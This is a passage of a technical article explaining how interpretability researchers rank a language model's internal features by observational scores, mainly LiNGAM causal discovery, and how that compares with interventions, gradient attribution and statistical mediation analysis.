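# Ranking a neural network's internal features by causal discovery on observed activations

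## Why features are ranked before they are tested

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the preceding text. It makes each prediction through dozens of layers of arithmetic, and interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of that arithmetic produce a given behaviour. The most direct way to find out is to change one part while the network runs and watch the output. A large model has too many parts to test them all this way, so researchers usually give every part a score that is quicker to compute, rank the parts by that score, and experiment only on the highest-ranked ones.

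Causal discovery, a branch of statistics, is one possible source of scores for ranking features. Its methods infer what causes what from data collected without intervening. One of them, LiNGAM, does this using non-Gaussian noise in the data. Most of the direct evidence on whether these methods rank a network's parts usefully comes from preprints from 2025 and 2026.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

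An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that a network computes internally while it processes an input. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers, and each layer passes on a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. Each of these numbers is called a neuron. Neurons would be convenient units to study, but *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that the concepts a person would recognise often lie along other directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. A feature is a neuron, a direction or another internal unit that someone proposes as carrying one meaning.

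Researchers commonly look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few active features drawn from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each feature has a fixed direction d. Its strength on the current token is f, which is zero or positive, and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one token. The researcher chooses the dictionary size m in advance.

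SAE dictionaries are large. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public set of SAEs for seven Qwen models, has dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer, with 50 or 100 active on each token. One of the seven models has 64 layers with 80,000 features each, or about five million in total. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 16,000 and 256,000 features at three sites in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. In four selected layers of each model, they trained dictionaries of up to a million features at one of the three sites. The largest of these dictionaries is from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fitted about 34 million features to a single middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 of those features were active on a token, and about 65% were never active in a sample of ten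 million tokens.

Researchers have not settled whether these dictionary entries are the units the model computes with. McDougall and colleagues call them latents to distinguish them from the concepts the model supposedly represents, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) expresses the same reservation. Sums of the entries also reconstruct the activations only partially. In the work of Templeton and colleagues, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

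### Interventions and what they cost

An intervention changes an activation inside the running network and records what happens to the output. The output in question is usually one number m, such as the log-probability of a particular next token. If a is the activation and a′ its new value, the effect on a prompt x is

effect = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposed.

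Ablation sets a feature to zero or to its average value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation in general. For an SAE feature, however, zero means that the feature is absent. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activations h, giving h′ = h + αd, where α sets the strength and a negative α suppresses the feature.

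Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one activation with its stored value. If the log-probability moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Patching isolates whatever differs between the two prompts, while ablating the same activation could disturb anything it carries, including the fact that the sentence is in English.

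Patching takes a lot of compute because research practice demands repeating it across layers, token positions and prompt pairs. A single patch needs only two prompts and three forward passes (runs of the network from input to output), according to *PatchLens* (2026). *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of separately patchable neurons at 2.7 billion for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. With SAEs, only the features active on a given input need checking, which *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) puts at hundreds out of 10,000 to 100,000. Even so, testing 300 active features on each of 20 tokens takes 6,000 forward passes for one short prompt.

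Gradient attribution avoids the sweep. It estimates an intervention's effect from the output's derivative with respect to the activation, multiplied by the size of the proposed change:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

One backward pass, the computation that training uses to get derivatives, gives ∂m/∂a for every activation at once. The estimate is linear, so it is inaccurate where the network's response curves. Kramár and colleagues found two typical failures. In one, the activation is on a flat part of the response curve, so the derivative is close to zero even though a larger change would matter. In the other, a positive and a negative effect nearly cancel, so a small error in either outweighs the net effect.

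| Method | Cost for *n* prompts and *m* features |
|---|---|
| Ablation | *n* × *m* forward passes, more if each token position gets its own test |
| Steering | *n* × *m* forward passes per strength α, many more if the model has to write whole answers |
| Activation patching | *n* × *m* forward passes, plus two per prompt pair for the unpatched runs |
| Gradient attribution | one backward pass per prompt, whatever *m* is, plus one or two forward passes |
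| Observational score | one forward pass per prompt, whatever *m* is |

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the standard example of a search built on interventions. Marks and colleagues took sentence openings such as "The parents" and measured how strongly a model favours the right verb form over the wrong one. They used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each SAE feature, kept the features above a threshold, and did the same for the connections between them. The plain gradient underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they averaged it over ten points between the original and the patched activation. After this selection, they ran actual interventions on held-out sentences, setting everything outside the circuit to its average value and checking how much of the behaviour survived. About 100 units accounted for most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M,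 a very small model, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. When the units were neurons, accounting for half the behaviour took roughly 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the SAEs, because some of the SAE units are large error terms that hold whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the test.

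### Observing and intervening

An observational score is a number computed from recorded activations and outputs alone, without changing the network or taking its gradients. Examples include a feature's average activity and its correlation with the output. As in the rest of science, a correlation may not be causal, and a small invented example shows how relying on these scores can mislead researchers studying a network.

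Let T stand for how strongly a prompt concerns France. Feature A is active on French food, feature B on France as a country, and Y is the log-probability that the next word is "Paris". Suppose that

A = T + e₁
B = T + e₂
Y = 2B + e₃

where T and the three error terms are independent, each with variance 1. The network is deterministic, so the errors stand for whatever else varies from prompt to prompt. Someone who records A and Y over many prompts will find a correlation of 0.47, and a regression line on which Y rises by 1 for every unit of A. Now steer A up by one unit. Y does not move, because A appears nowhere in its equation. Steering B by one unit moves Y by 2.

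These three lines are a structural equation model, which gives each variable as a function of its direct causes plus an error term. An intervention removes the equation of the variable it sets and leaves the others unchanged. The causal graph shows the same causal relations as arrows from cause to effect, with no cycles: T → A, T → B and B → Y. T is a confounder of A and Y, a common cause that makes them vary together. It affects A directly and Y through B. Methods that work from passive data often assume causal sufficiency, meaning that every common cause of the measured variables is also measured. Data on A and Y alone violate this assumption because they leave out T.

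If all the errors are Gaussian, no analysis of A and Y alone could have found the true effect of A on Y. The rival model Y = A + e, with an error variance of 7, produces exactly the same joint distribution of A and Y, and in that model steering A by one unit moves Y by 1. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. The effect of A on Y is therefore not identifiable here, and more prompts would not help.

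Recording B as well helps, because a regression of Y on both features gives A a coefficient of 0 and B a coefficient of 2. This works only if the two features sometimes differ. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives the limiting case, in which two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first activation predicts an effect of 1, but its true effect is 0.

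Unlike an economy or a human body, a neural network is open to full inspection. Mueller and colleagues note that its computation graph is already a full causal graph, though one too big to read. Researchers therefore don't have to rely on passive data, but for some years they did, training small classifiers called probes to read grammatical and other properties off the activations. Mueller and colleagues report that these studies often lacked causal checks, and they think this pushed the field towards interventions.

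Observational scores are still used. *Qwen-Scope* describes the common method for choosing which features to steer, which is to collect examples with and without some property and take the features whose average activity differs most between the two sets. In one of its case studies, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. Sorting features by activity turned up a Chinese-language feature, and suppressing it removed the stray text. A very simple score worked in this case, but it is a single example chosen as an illustration, with no count of the failures.

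### What makes a ranking good

For a given set of prompts, pool of candidate features and behaviour, researchers rank the features by an observational score and then test the top k by intervention. The ranking is good if those k include more features with real effects on the behaviour than the top k from a random ordering or a simpler score.

What counts as a "real effect" depends on the intervention, the minimum effect size, and whether the sign matters, and researchers have to choose and report all three. Different interventions on the same component can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when an experimenter ablates the usual one, which makes an important component look minor. In one case, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

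Precision among the top k is the share of the first k features that pass the test. If one candidate in a hundred has a real effect, 20 features drawn at random will include 0.2 with a real effect on average. A ranking with six in its first 20 has a precision of 0.3, thirty times the random rate. The random draw should include only features that are active on the prompts being tested. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so if the draw came from the whole dictionary, any score that skips inactive features would look much better than random in an ablation test.

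Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then ablated every active feature to rank the features by their true effect on "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the largest gradient attributions. The California feature, clearly a step in the reasoning, ranked only 97th by activity. The example is a single prompt that Templeton and colleagues call somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that a naive observational score can be much worse than a gradient at identifying the features with the largest effects.

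A stricter measure is how often, over many tasks, the score ranks first the feature that actually has the largest effect. Guo and colleagues use this measure and give an example of a miss. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the feature that an observational method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common such misses are.

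Rank correlation compares the whole ranking with the ordering by measured effect. It runs from 1 for perfect agreement through 0 for none to −1 for a complete reversal. Because it counts every feature, and most have effects close to zero, the arbitrary order among those can produce a low score even for a ranking that has the right few features at the top.

Kramár and colleagues prefer to judge a ranking by its cost of verified recall, the total number of forward passes needed to compute the scores and then test down the list until the K features with the largest true effects have all been found. This measure rightly treats the two kinds of error differently. A false alarm wastes one test, and that test reveals the error. A feature with a large effect but a low rank stays unfound unless someone tests nearly everything, which ranking was supposed to avoid.

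None of these measures requires the score to get the size of an effect right. A score that overstates every effect a hundredfold still ranks the features perfectly. In the France example, the effect of A is not identifiable from A and Y, but correlation still puts B (0.94) above A (0.47), which is the right order for testing. Correlation can also give the wrong order. If the output also depends on the topic by another route, so that Y = 2B + 5T + e₃, and A follows the topic more closely, with an error variance of 0.1, the correlations become 0.91 for A and 0.87 for B. A then ranks first even though it has no effect. Guo and colleagues prove that observational scores in general determine neither the size nor the sign of an intervention's first-order effect, but still consider them useful for finding candidates. Only a comparison with measured effects can show how useful they are.

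Random order is a weak baseline for a ranking, and gradient attribution is a stronger one. Gradient attribution needs only one backward pass per prompt beyond the forward pass that any recording requires, and in the case studies of Templeton and colleagues it correlated at 0.8 with the true ablation effects. An observational score saves very little computing time by comparison, so it would have to find features that gradients miss or work where no gradient is available, for instance when only stored activations remain or when the outcome is a human reader's verdict on a finished answer.

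## How LiNGAM finds causal direction without experiments

In the France example, Gaussian errors allowed two different models to produce identical data. LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, assumes that the errors are not Gaussian. With non-Gaussian errors, the distribution of the data depends on which variable is the cause, and under some further assumptions this is enough to recover the whole causal graph.

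### The model and its assumptions

LiNGAM gives each of p measured variables one linear equation. In matrix form, the equations are

x = Bx + e

where x is the vector of variables with their averages subtracted, and e is the vector of error terms. The entry bᵢⱼ of the matrix B is the direct effect of xⱼ on xᵢ. It is the amount by which xᵢ moves when an experimenter raises xⱼ by one unit and holds the other variables fixed. A zero entry means that the causal graph has no arrow from xⱼ to xᵢ. To rank a network's features, a researcher would put their recorded strengths into x, with the output as one more variable.

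The model rests on four assumptions:

- Every variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an error (linearity).
- There are no cycles, so some ordering of the variables puts every cause before its effects.
- The errors are independent of each other, and at most one of them is Gaussian.
- There are no hidden common causes (causal sufficiency).

The last two assumptions overlap because a hidden common cause of two variables enters both of their error terms and makes those errors dependent. LiNGAM's guarantees apply to a network's activations only if the activations meet the assumptions.

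### How non-Gaussian errors reveal the direction

Two variables are enough to show the idea. Let

x₁ = e₁
x₂ = 0.8x₁ + e₂

where the two errors are independent and uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, which gives each a variance of 1. Someone who has only the data can fit a regression line in either direction. Regressing x₂ on x₁ gives a slope of 0.8 and leaves e₂ as the residual, which is independent of x₁. Regressing x₁ on x₂ gives a slope of 0.8/1.64 = 0.488 and leaves the residual

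r = x₁ − 0.488x₂ = 0.610e₁ − 0.488e₂

A least-squares residual is always uncorrelated with the predictor, so correlation cannot separate the two directions. But r and x₂ are not independent, because both contain e₁ and e₂. When x₂ is 0, r equals x₁ and can lie anywhere between −1.73 and 1.73. When x₂ is at its maximum of 3.12, both errors must be at their maximum, so r is 0.21. The spread of r therefore shrinks as x₂ moves away from zero. As a result, the covariance of r² and x₂² is about −0.57, while that of e₂² and x₁² is zero.

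If the errors were Gaussian, the covariance between the predictor and the residual would be zero in both directions. Uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are also independent, so r would be independent of x₂ and would qualify as an error term. The backward model x₁ = 0.488x₂ + r, with an error variance of 0.61, would then produce exactly the same distribution of data as the true model. The same problem arises with more than two variables. *Learning Gaussian DAG Models without Condition Number Bounds* (2025) notes that finding the graph of a linear model with Gaussian errors is impossible in general.

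*AdaPS-LiNGAM* (Yanashima, Kanamori and Suzuki, 2026) traces the asymmetry to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Under this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. Since r and x₂ share e₁ and e₂, they could be independent only if both errors were Gaussian. One non-Gaussian error is enough to determine the direction, so LiNGAM tolerates one Gaussian error.

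The theorem is about exact distributions, and the trace can be hard to detect in a finite sample. Suppose both errors have the same excess kurtosis κ, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. The covariance of the squares is then 0.476κ. At κ = −0.1 it is only −0.048, and it takes roughly 7,000 samples before that is twice its standard error. Nearly Gaussian errors are therefore almost as bad as Gaussian ones unless there is a lot of data.

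Hyvärinen and Smith (2013), in *Pairwise Likelihood Ratios for Estimation of Non-Gaussian Structural Equation Models*, derived a more general test from the likelihoods of the two models. For each direction, it adds the non-Gaussianity of the predictor to that of the residual, and picks the direction with the larger sum. This works because a mixture of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. In the example, the predictor and residual in the true direction are x₁ and e₂, each with an excess kurtosis of −1.2, while in the wrong direction they are x₂ and r, each at −0.63. Hyvärinen and Smith show that with enough data, the test amounts to choosing the direction in which the predictor and residual are closer to independent.

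### DirectLiNGAM step by step

Solving the model for x gives x = (I − B)⁻¹e, where I is the identity matrix. The measured variables are therefore mixtures of independent sources. The first LiNGAM algorithm, from 2006, recovered those sources by independent component analysis (ICA), an iterative search that can settle on a wrong answer if it starts badly. Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues (2011), in *DirectLiNGAM*, replaced the search with a procedure that takes a fixed number of steps:

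1. Take each variable in turn as a candidate. Regress every other variable on it, measure how strongly the candidate depends on each residual, and add up these measurements.
2. Put the candidate with the smallest total next in the causal order.
3. Replace each remaining variable with its residual from the regression on the chosen variable.
4. Repeat the first three steps on these residuals until one variable is left, and put it last.
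5. Return to the original data and regress each variable on those before it in the order. The coefficients, usually after pruning the unnecessary ones, are the estimate of B.

A variable with no causes among the others is exogenous. Shimizu and colleagues prove that an exogenous variable is independent of all its residuals, while any other variable shares its error term with at least one of its residuals. They also prove that the residuals from the third step follow a LiNGAM model with the same causal order, so the same test can find the next variable.

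The tutorial for the LiNGAM package in Python runs the algorithm on 1,000 simulated samples of six variables. Call five of them features and the sixth the output Y. The equations are then

F₁ = e₁
F₂ = 3F₁ + e₂
F₃ = 6F₁ + e₃
F₄ = 3F₂ + 2F₃ + e₄
F₅ = 4F₂ + e₅
Y = 8F₂ − F₃ + e₆

with every error uniform between 0 and 1. In the first round only F₁ is exogenous. Regressing it out leaves e₂ in place of F₂ and e₃ in place of F₃, so either of these can come next. The program returned the order F₁, F₂, F₃, F₄, Y, F₅, which is correct. It estimated the coefficients in Y's equation as 7.98 and −1.00. Its largest error was on the effect of F₁ on F₃, which it put at 5.59 instead of 6.

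The package can also test whether the estimated errors are independent, as the model requires. In the tutorial, 4 of the 15 pairs of errors clearly fail, with p-values of 0.001 or less, even though the simulated data satisfy every assumption. The inaccurate coefficients probably explain this. An estimate of 5.59 leaves about 0.41F₁ in the error for F₃, and a similar shortfall leaves some of F₂ in the error for F₅. Each of the four failing pairs includes one of these two errors. A failed test can therefore result from either a poor fit or a broken assumption.

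A correct answer is guaranteed only if the data meet all the assumptions and the sample is infinite. In finite samples, mistakes can build up. Suzuki (2026) points out in *Bayesian ICA for Causal Discovery* that DirectLiNGAM never reconsiders a variable after placing it, so a wrong choice in an early round can cause errors in all the later ones.

### Ranking features by total effect

B contains direct effects, but an intervention on a feature moves the output by every available route. The total effects are the entries of

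A = (I − B)⁻¹ = I + B + B² + …

where each entry adds up the directed paths from one variable to another, and each path contributes the product of its coefficients. Two paths lead from F₁ to Y in the tutorial's model. The one through F₂ contributes 3 × 8 = 24 and the one through F₃ contributes 6 × (−1) = −6, so raising F₁ by one unit raises Y by 18. Shimizu and colleagues define these total effects without using them to rank anything. To get a ranking, a researcher takes the row of A that belongs to the output and sorts the features by absolute value.

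The true coefficients give the following scores:

| Feature | Total effect on Y | Effect of a change of one standard deviation | Coefficient when regressing Y on all five | Correlation with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ | 18 | 5.2 | 0 | 0.911 |
| F₂ | 8 | 7.3 | 8 | 0.993 |
| F₃ | −1 | −1.8 | −1 | 0.891 |
| F₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 |
| F₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.990 |

Correlation ranks F₅ second and F₄ third, although neither affects Y. A regression on all five features gets those two right but also gives F₁ a coefficient of zero, because F₁ affects Y only through F₂ and F₃, which are already in the regression. A researcher who trusted the regression would never test F₁, the feature that moves Y most per unit. The causal graph helps because it shows which features lie between another feature and the output. The program's estimated coefficients give total effects of 18.3, 8.0, −1.0, 0 and 0, which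 match the true ranking.

The right units depend on the planned intervention. If every feature will be steered by the same amount, the total effect per unit is the right measure. Ablation changes a feature by its distance from zero or from its average, so the typical size of that change matters too. F₂ varies about three times as much as F₁, and it ranks first when effects are measured per standard deviation.

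### Running time and sample size

In each round, DirectLiNGAM regresses every remaining variable on each of the others, using the full sample. For p variables, this takes about p³/3 regressions in total. That is 333,300 regressions for 100 variables and more than a trillion for 16,000, the size of the smaller dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2*.

In *AcceleratedLiNGAM*, Akinwande and Kolter (2024) reported that LiNGAM took seven hours on a server CPU to process a million samples of 100 variables. Their GPU version was up to 32 times faster, and they ran it on gene data with about 1,000 variables. If the running time kept growing with the cube of the number of variables, even the GPU version would need about a century for a million samples of 16,000 features. The running time also depends on the measure of dependence. The 2011 version used a kernel-based measure, which adds a term that grows with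 the fourth power of the number of variables, and it took about 20 hours of processor time for 2,000 samples of 100 variables. According to Suzuki, the current Python package uses Hyvärinen and Smith's faster measure by default.

Shimizu and colleagues tested accuracy on simulated data that met all the assumptions. They measured error as the square root of the sum of squared errors in the entries of B. On sparse graphs with 10 variables, the median error fell from 0.48 with 500 samples to 0.21 with 2,000. With 100 variables, it fell from 5.75 to 2.35. Given the sizes of the simulated coefficients, a graph with no causal links would have had an error of roughly 10 to 16 on the 100-variable data. The older ICA algorithm did worse than that, with errors of 37 to 44. Each reported error is a median over only five datasets.

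Yanashima and colleagues prove that DirectLiNGAM cannot finish when there are fewer samples than variables. After centring, n samples span at most n − 1 dimensions, and each round of regression removes one of them. After at most n − 1 rounds, every residual is zero, but at least two variables still have no place in the order. For a dictionary of 16,000 features, DirectLiNGAM therefore needs at least 16,000 samples to finish, whether or not the resulting order is accurate.

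AdaPS-LiNGAM avoids the dead end by regressing each variable on only those already placed variables whose influence reaches it without passing through another placed variable. In a simple chain of causes, only one variable is needed, however long the chain. But Yanashima and colleagues calculate that in one family of random graphs, where no variable has more than three direct causes, the number needed still grows to at least about a quarter of p on average. For a different algorithm, *Learning linear non-Gaussian directed acyclic graph with diverging number of nodes* (2021) proves that the required sample grows only with a power of the logarithm of p, if other properties of the graph stay fixed. This is encouraging for large dictionaries, but the result is asymptotic and doesn't give the number of prompts a particular dictionary would need.

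DirectLiNGAM has less to work out when part of the causal order is already known. It accepts this knowledge as a table that records, for any pair of variables, whether one lies downstream of the other. When Shimizu and colleagues filled in about half of this table for 100 variables and 500 samples, the median computing time fell from 2.35 hours to 48 minutes and the error from 5.75 to 4.94. A neural network's architecture determines much of this table, since an activation cannot affect an earlier layer in the same forward pass and the output cannot affect any feature. If the order is completely known, only the final regressions remain, and the non-Gaussian errors are not used to find the direction.

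For now, LiNGAM can realistically rank a hundred to a thousand features that have already been selected using a score that takes less compute. With a hundred features, a researcher might do just as well to intervene on every one instead of ranking them.

### Allowing for hidden common causes

Selecting a pool also creates a statistical problem, because any feature left out that affects two features in the pool becomes a hidden common cause. Several variants of LiNGAM allow for hidden causes, but they return less definite answers or need other assumptions.

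Hoyer, Shimizu and Kerminen, in *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models*, showed that with hidden common causes the data no longer single out one model, but narrow the possibilities to a finite set. The France example shows how this happens. Keep the topic T unrecorded, make the errors non-Gaussian, and this time give feature A a real effect of 1 on the output:

A = T + e₁
Y = A + 2T + u = 3T + e₁ + u

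where u collects everything else that affects Y. From enough data on A and Y, ICA can recover the weights of the three sources T, e₁ and u. But it cannot tell whether T or e₁ is the hidden common cause, with the other as A's own error. If T is the hidden cause, the effect of A on Y is 1. If e₁ is, the same data fit Y = 3A − 2e₁ + u, and the effect is 3. More prompts would not decide between the two.

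The method does better in the original version of the example, where A had no effect on Y. The rival models then need a hidden cause whose two routes to the same variable cancel exactly. Hoyer and colleagues assume that exact cancellation doesn't happen, so only the correct answer, an effect of zero, remains. This improves on the Gaussian case, which left the effect undetermined.

The set of possible models can be large. Hoyer and colleagues bound it by the number of ways to choose which sources are hidden, which is (Nₒ + Nₕ)!/(Nₒ! Nₕ!) for Nₒ observed and Nₕ hidden variables. This allows up to 66 models for ten observed and two hidden variables, and up to 97 million for 100 observed and five hidden. Many candidates fail the method's later checks, so the actual number may be much smaller. The method also depends on overcomplete ICA, which has to find more sources than there are recorded variables.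 *ParceLiNGAM* (2013) describes overcomplete ICA as often unreliable and liable to get stuck in local optima.

Cai, Gao and Hara (2025) review the alternatives in *Causal Discovery for Linear DAGs with Dependent Latent Variables via Higher-order Cumulants*. Some methods, including ParceLiNGAM, use regressions and independence tests to find the structure among variables that share no hidden cause, but may fail to determine the direction for pairs that do share one. Others use higher-order cumulants, statistics that describe the shape of a distribution beyond its variance, and get more definite answers by restricting which graphs are allowed. Cai and colleagues' own method assumes that each observed variable has exactly one hidden parent and that each hidden variable has at least two children.

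Suzuki instead searches all possible orders for the one that leaves the errors closest to independent. This always produces a complete order, and in his simulations with hidden causes it often beat DirectLiNGAM. But the order with the least dependent errors may not be the causal one.

Ranking features requires only their effects on one output, not the whole causal graph. *Causal Effect Identification in LiNGAM Models with Latent Confounders* (2024) shows that some effects can be identifiable when others in the same model are not, and gives conditions on the graph for determining which ones are. A researcher could in principle rank the features whose effects are identifiable and mark the rest as unknown.

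### Other algorithms and the problem of scale

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses conditional independence tests. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables and removes an edge if the pair is independent given some set of other variables. In the tutorial's model, F₁ and Y are independent given F₂ and F₃, so PC removes the edge between them. It then looks for two unconnected variables that are both joined to a third. If the third was not in the set that made them independent, both edges must point into it. This gives F₂ → Y ← F₃.

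PC works with Gaussian data, but it often leaves edges without a direction. In the tutorial's model it cannot orient the edge between F₂ and F₅, because a graph with F₅ → F₂ implies the same conditional independences. PC therefore cannot determine whether F₅ affects Y, but LiNGAM can. PC also assumes that effects along different paths never cancel exactly, an assumption DirectLiNGAM does not need. An extension of PC called FCI allows for hidden common causes, but Cai and colleagues note that it is slow and often fails to determine directions.

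NOTEARS, from 2018, turns the search for a graph into a continuous optimization problem. It looks for a matrix W of connection weights that predicts each variable from the others with a small squared error, plus a penalty on the size of the weights. To rule out cycles, it requires that

trace(exp(W∘W)) − p = 0

where W∘W is W with every entry squared. The left side adds up the weights around all closed loops, so it is zero exactly when there are none. Because it is a smooth function, a standard optimizer can adjust all the weights at once. DAGMA, a later method of the same family, replaces the exponential with a logarithm of a determinant.

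These methods look fast and accurate in simulations, but Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that much of their success came from the scale of the variables. The two-variable example shows why. A variable with no causes in the model contributes its whole variance to the squared error. The total error is 1 + 1 = 2 for the true direction, x₁ → x₂, and 1.64 + 0.61 = 2.25 for the reverse, so least squares gives the correct direction. If x₁ is recorded in units half as large, its values double. The totals become 4 + 1 = 5 for the true direction and 1.64 + 2.44 = 4.08 for the reverse, so least squares gives the wrong direction. With two variables, least squares always treats the one with the smaller variance as the cause.

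This habit tends to work on simulated data, because each variable's variance includes what it inherits from its causes as well as its own. Reisach and colleagues measured the share of directed paths that run from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, where chance would give 0.5. A naive method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on those before it performed as well as NOTEARS. NOTEARS did far worse when they rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, whereas DirectLiNGAM's criterion does not depend on scale. On a real dataset of protein signals the share was only 0.57, so variance was a poor guide to the causal order there.

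Reisach and colleagues did not test DAGMA, which came later, but the same concern applies when it uses a squared-error loss. Some recent benchmarks, including *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability-Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026), standardize every variable first, which removes the pattern in the variances. However, Reisach and colleagues show that a method can still infer the causal order in simulated data from the correlations, which tend to grow stronger along a causal chain.

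On simulated graphs of ten variables, Akinwande and Kolter also found that DirectLiNGAM recovered the graphs accurately, while NOTEARS had an F1 score of 0.79 (which penalises both false and missed edges, and is 1 for a perfect graph) and a structural Hamming distance of 2.5 edges on average. The simulated data met LiNGAM's assumptions exactly, which favours DirectLiNGAM.

The scale of an SAE feature is partly a convention. Doubling a feature's direction d and halving its strength f leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the variance of f to a quarter. A researcher who fits NOTEARS or DAGMA to recorded features can check whether the ranking depends on scale by standardizing the features, refitting and comparing the two rankings. Sorting the features by variance alone gives another baseline.

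## Mediation analysis with and without interventions

LiNGAM aims to recover every arrow among the recorded variables, which is more than many researchers need. Often they have two versions of a prompt that produce different outputs, and they want to know which features the change in prompt acts through. A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome, and mediation analysis measures how much of the effect passes through it.

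*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduces mediation analysis with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug acts on a disease but also gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. In a network, the version of the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a feature corresponds to the aspirin.

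### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let T be 0 or 1, depending on which version of the prompt the model receives. M(t) is the value the mediator takes under version t, and Y(t, m) is the output when the version is t and the mediator has the value m. The three effects, averaged over many prompts, are

total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))
natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

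The direct effect is the change in the output when the prompt changes but the mediator keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the prompt stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had under the changed prompt. Some statisticians instead define the indirect effect with the prompt changed, as Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), so that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. The two definitions agree if the mediator affects the output equally under both prompts.

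Y(0, M(1)) is the outcome for a patient who doesn't take the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. Nobody can observe this in medicine, but researchers can produce it in a network with two runs. Vig and colleagues did this with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They express the total effect as a proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they stored its value from the run on "man" and inserted it into the run on "nurse".

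They also tested attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, on pairs of sentences that differed by a pronoun. In the small version of GPT-2, replacing ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as replacing all of them.

### Two meanings of "causal mediation analysis"

Vig and colleagues used activation patching, which interpretability researchers have called causal mediation analysis ever since. Mueller and colleagues note that a "causal method" in this field generally means one that intervenes. Their formula for the indirect effect compares a normal run with one in which the experimenter sets the mediator to another value. This value may come from a second prompt, or it may be an average or zero, so the effect of an ordinary ablation also counts as an indirect effect. An ablation has no second prompt, so its indirect effect is not part of any total effect.

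The term "mediation analysis" is still used in its interventional sense. *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports that steering worked better on attention heads selected with this kind of analysis than on heads selected with correlational-probe baselines.

In medicine and the social sciences, researchers often cannot set the mediator, so they estimate the indirect effect from observational data. Only this statistical version of mediation analysis gives an observational score. Readers can't tell from the word "mediation" in a paper's title whether the study changed any activations.

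### Estimating an indirect effect from passive data

The usual estimate needs two regressions:

M = a₀ + aT + e₁
Y = c₀ + cT + bM + e₂

Here a is how much the prompt version shifts the mediator, and b is how much the output rises with the mediator among prompts of the same version. The product ab estimates the indirect effect, and c estimates the direct effect. To rank features, a researcher would fit both regressions for each feature and sort by the absolute value of ab. The regressions take very little computing, even for tens of thousands of features.

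The product can do better than correlation. In the France example, feature A correlated with the output without affecting it. If the researcher records the topic T and treats it as the cause, A's score drops to zero, because A does not help predict the output once the topic is known. B's score is 2, its true effect. The product also gives the right order in the harder version of the example, where correlation put A first.

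The estimate is correct only under an assumption that statisticians call sequential ignorability, plus the assumption that the regressions have the right form. Sequential ignorability has one part about the treatment and one about the mediator:

- The treatment is as good as random. No unmeasured factor affects both the treatment and the mediator, or both the treatment and the outcome.
- Among cases with the same treatment and the same measured background, the mediator is as good as random. It shares no unmeasured cause with the outcome.

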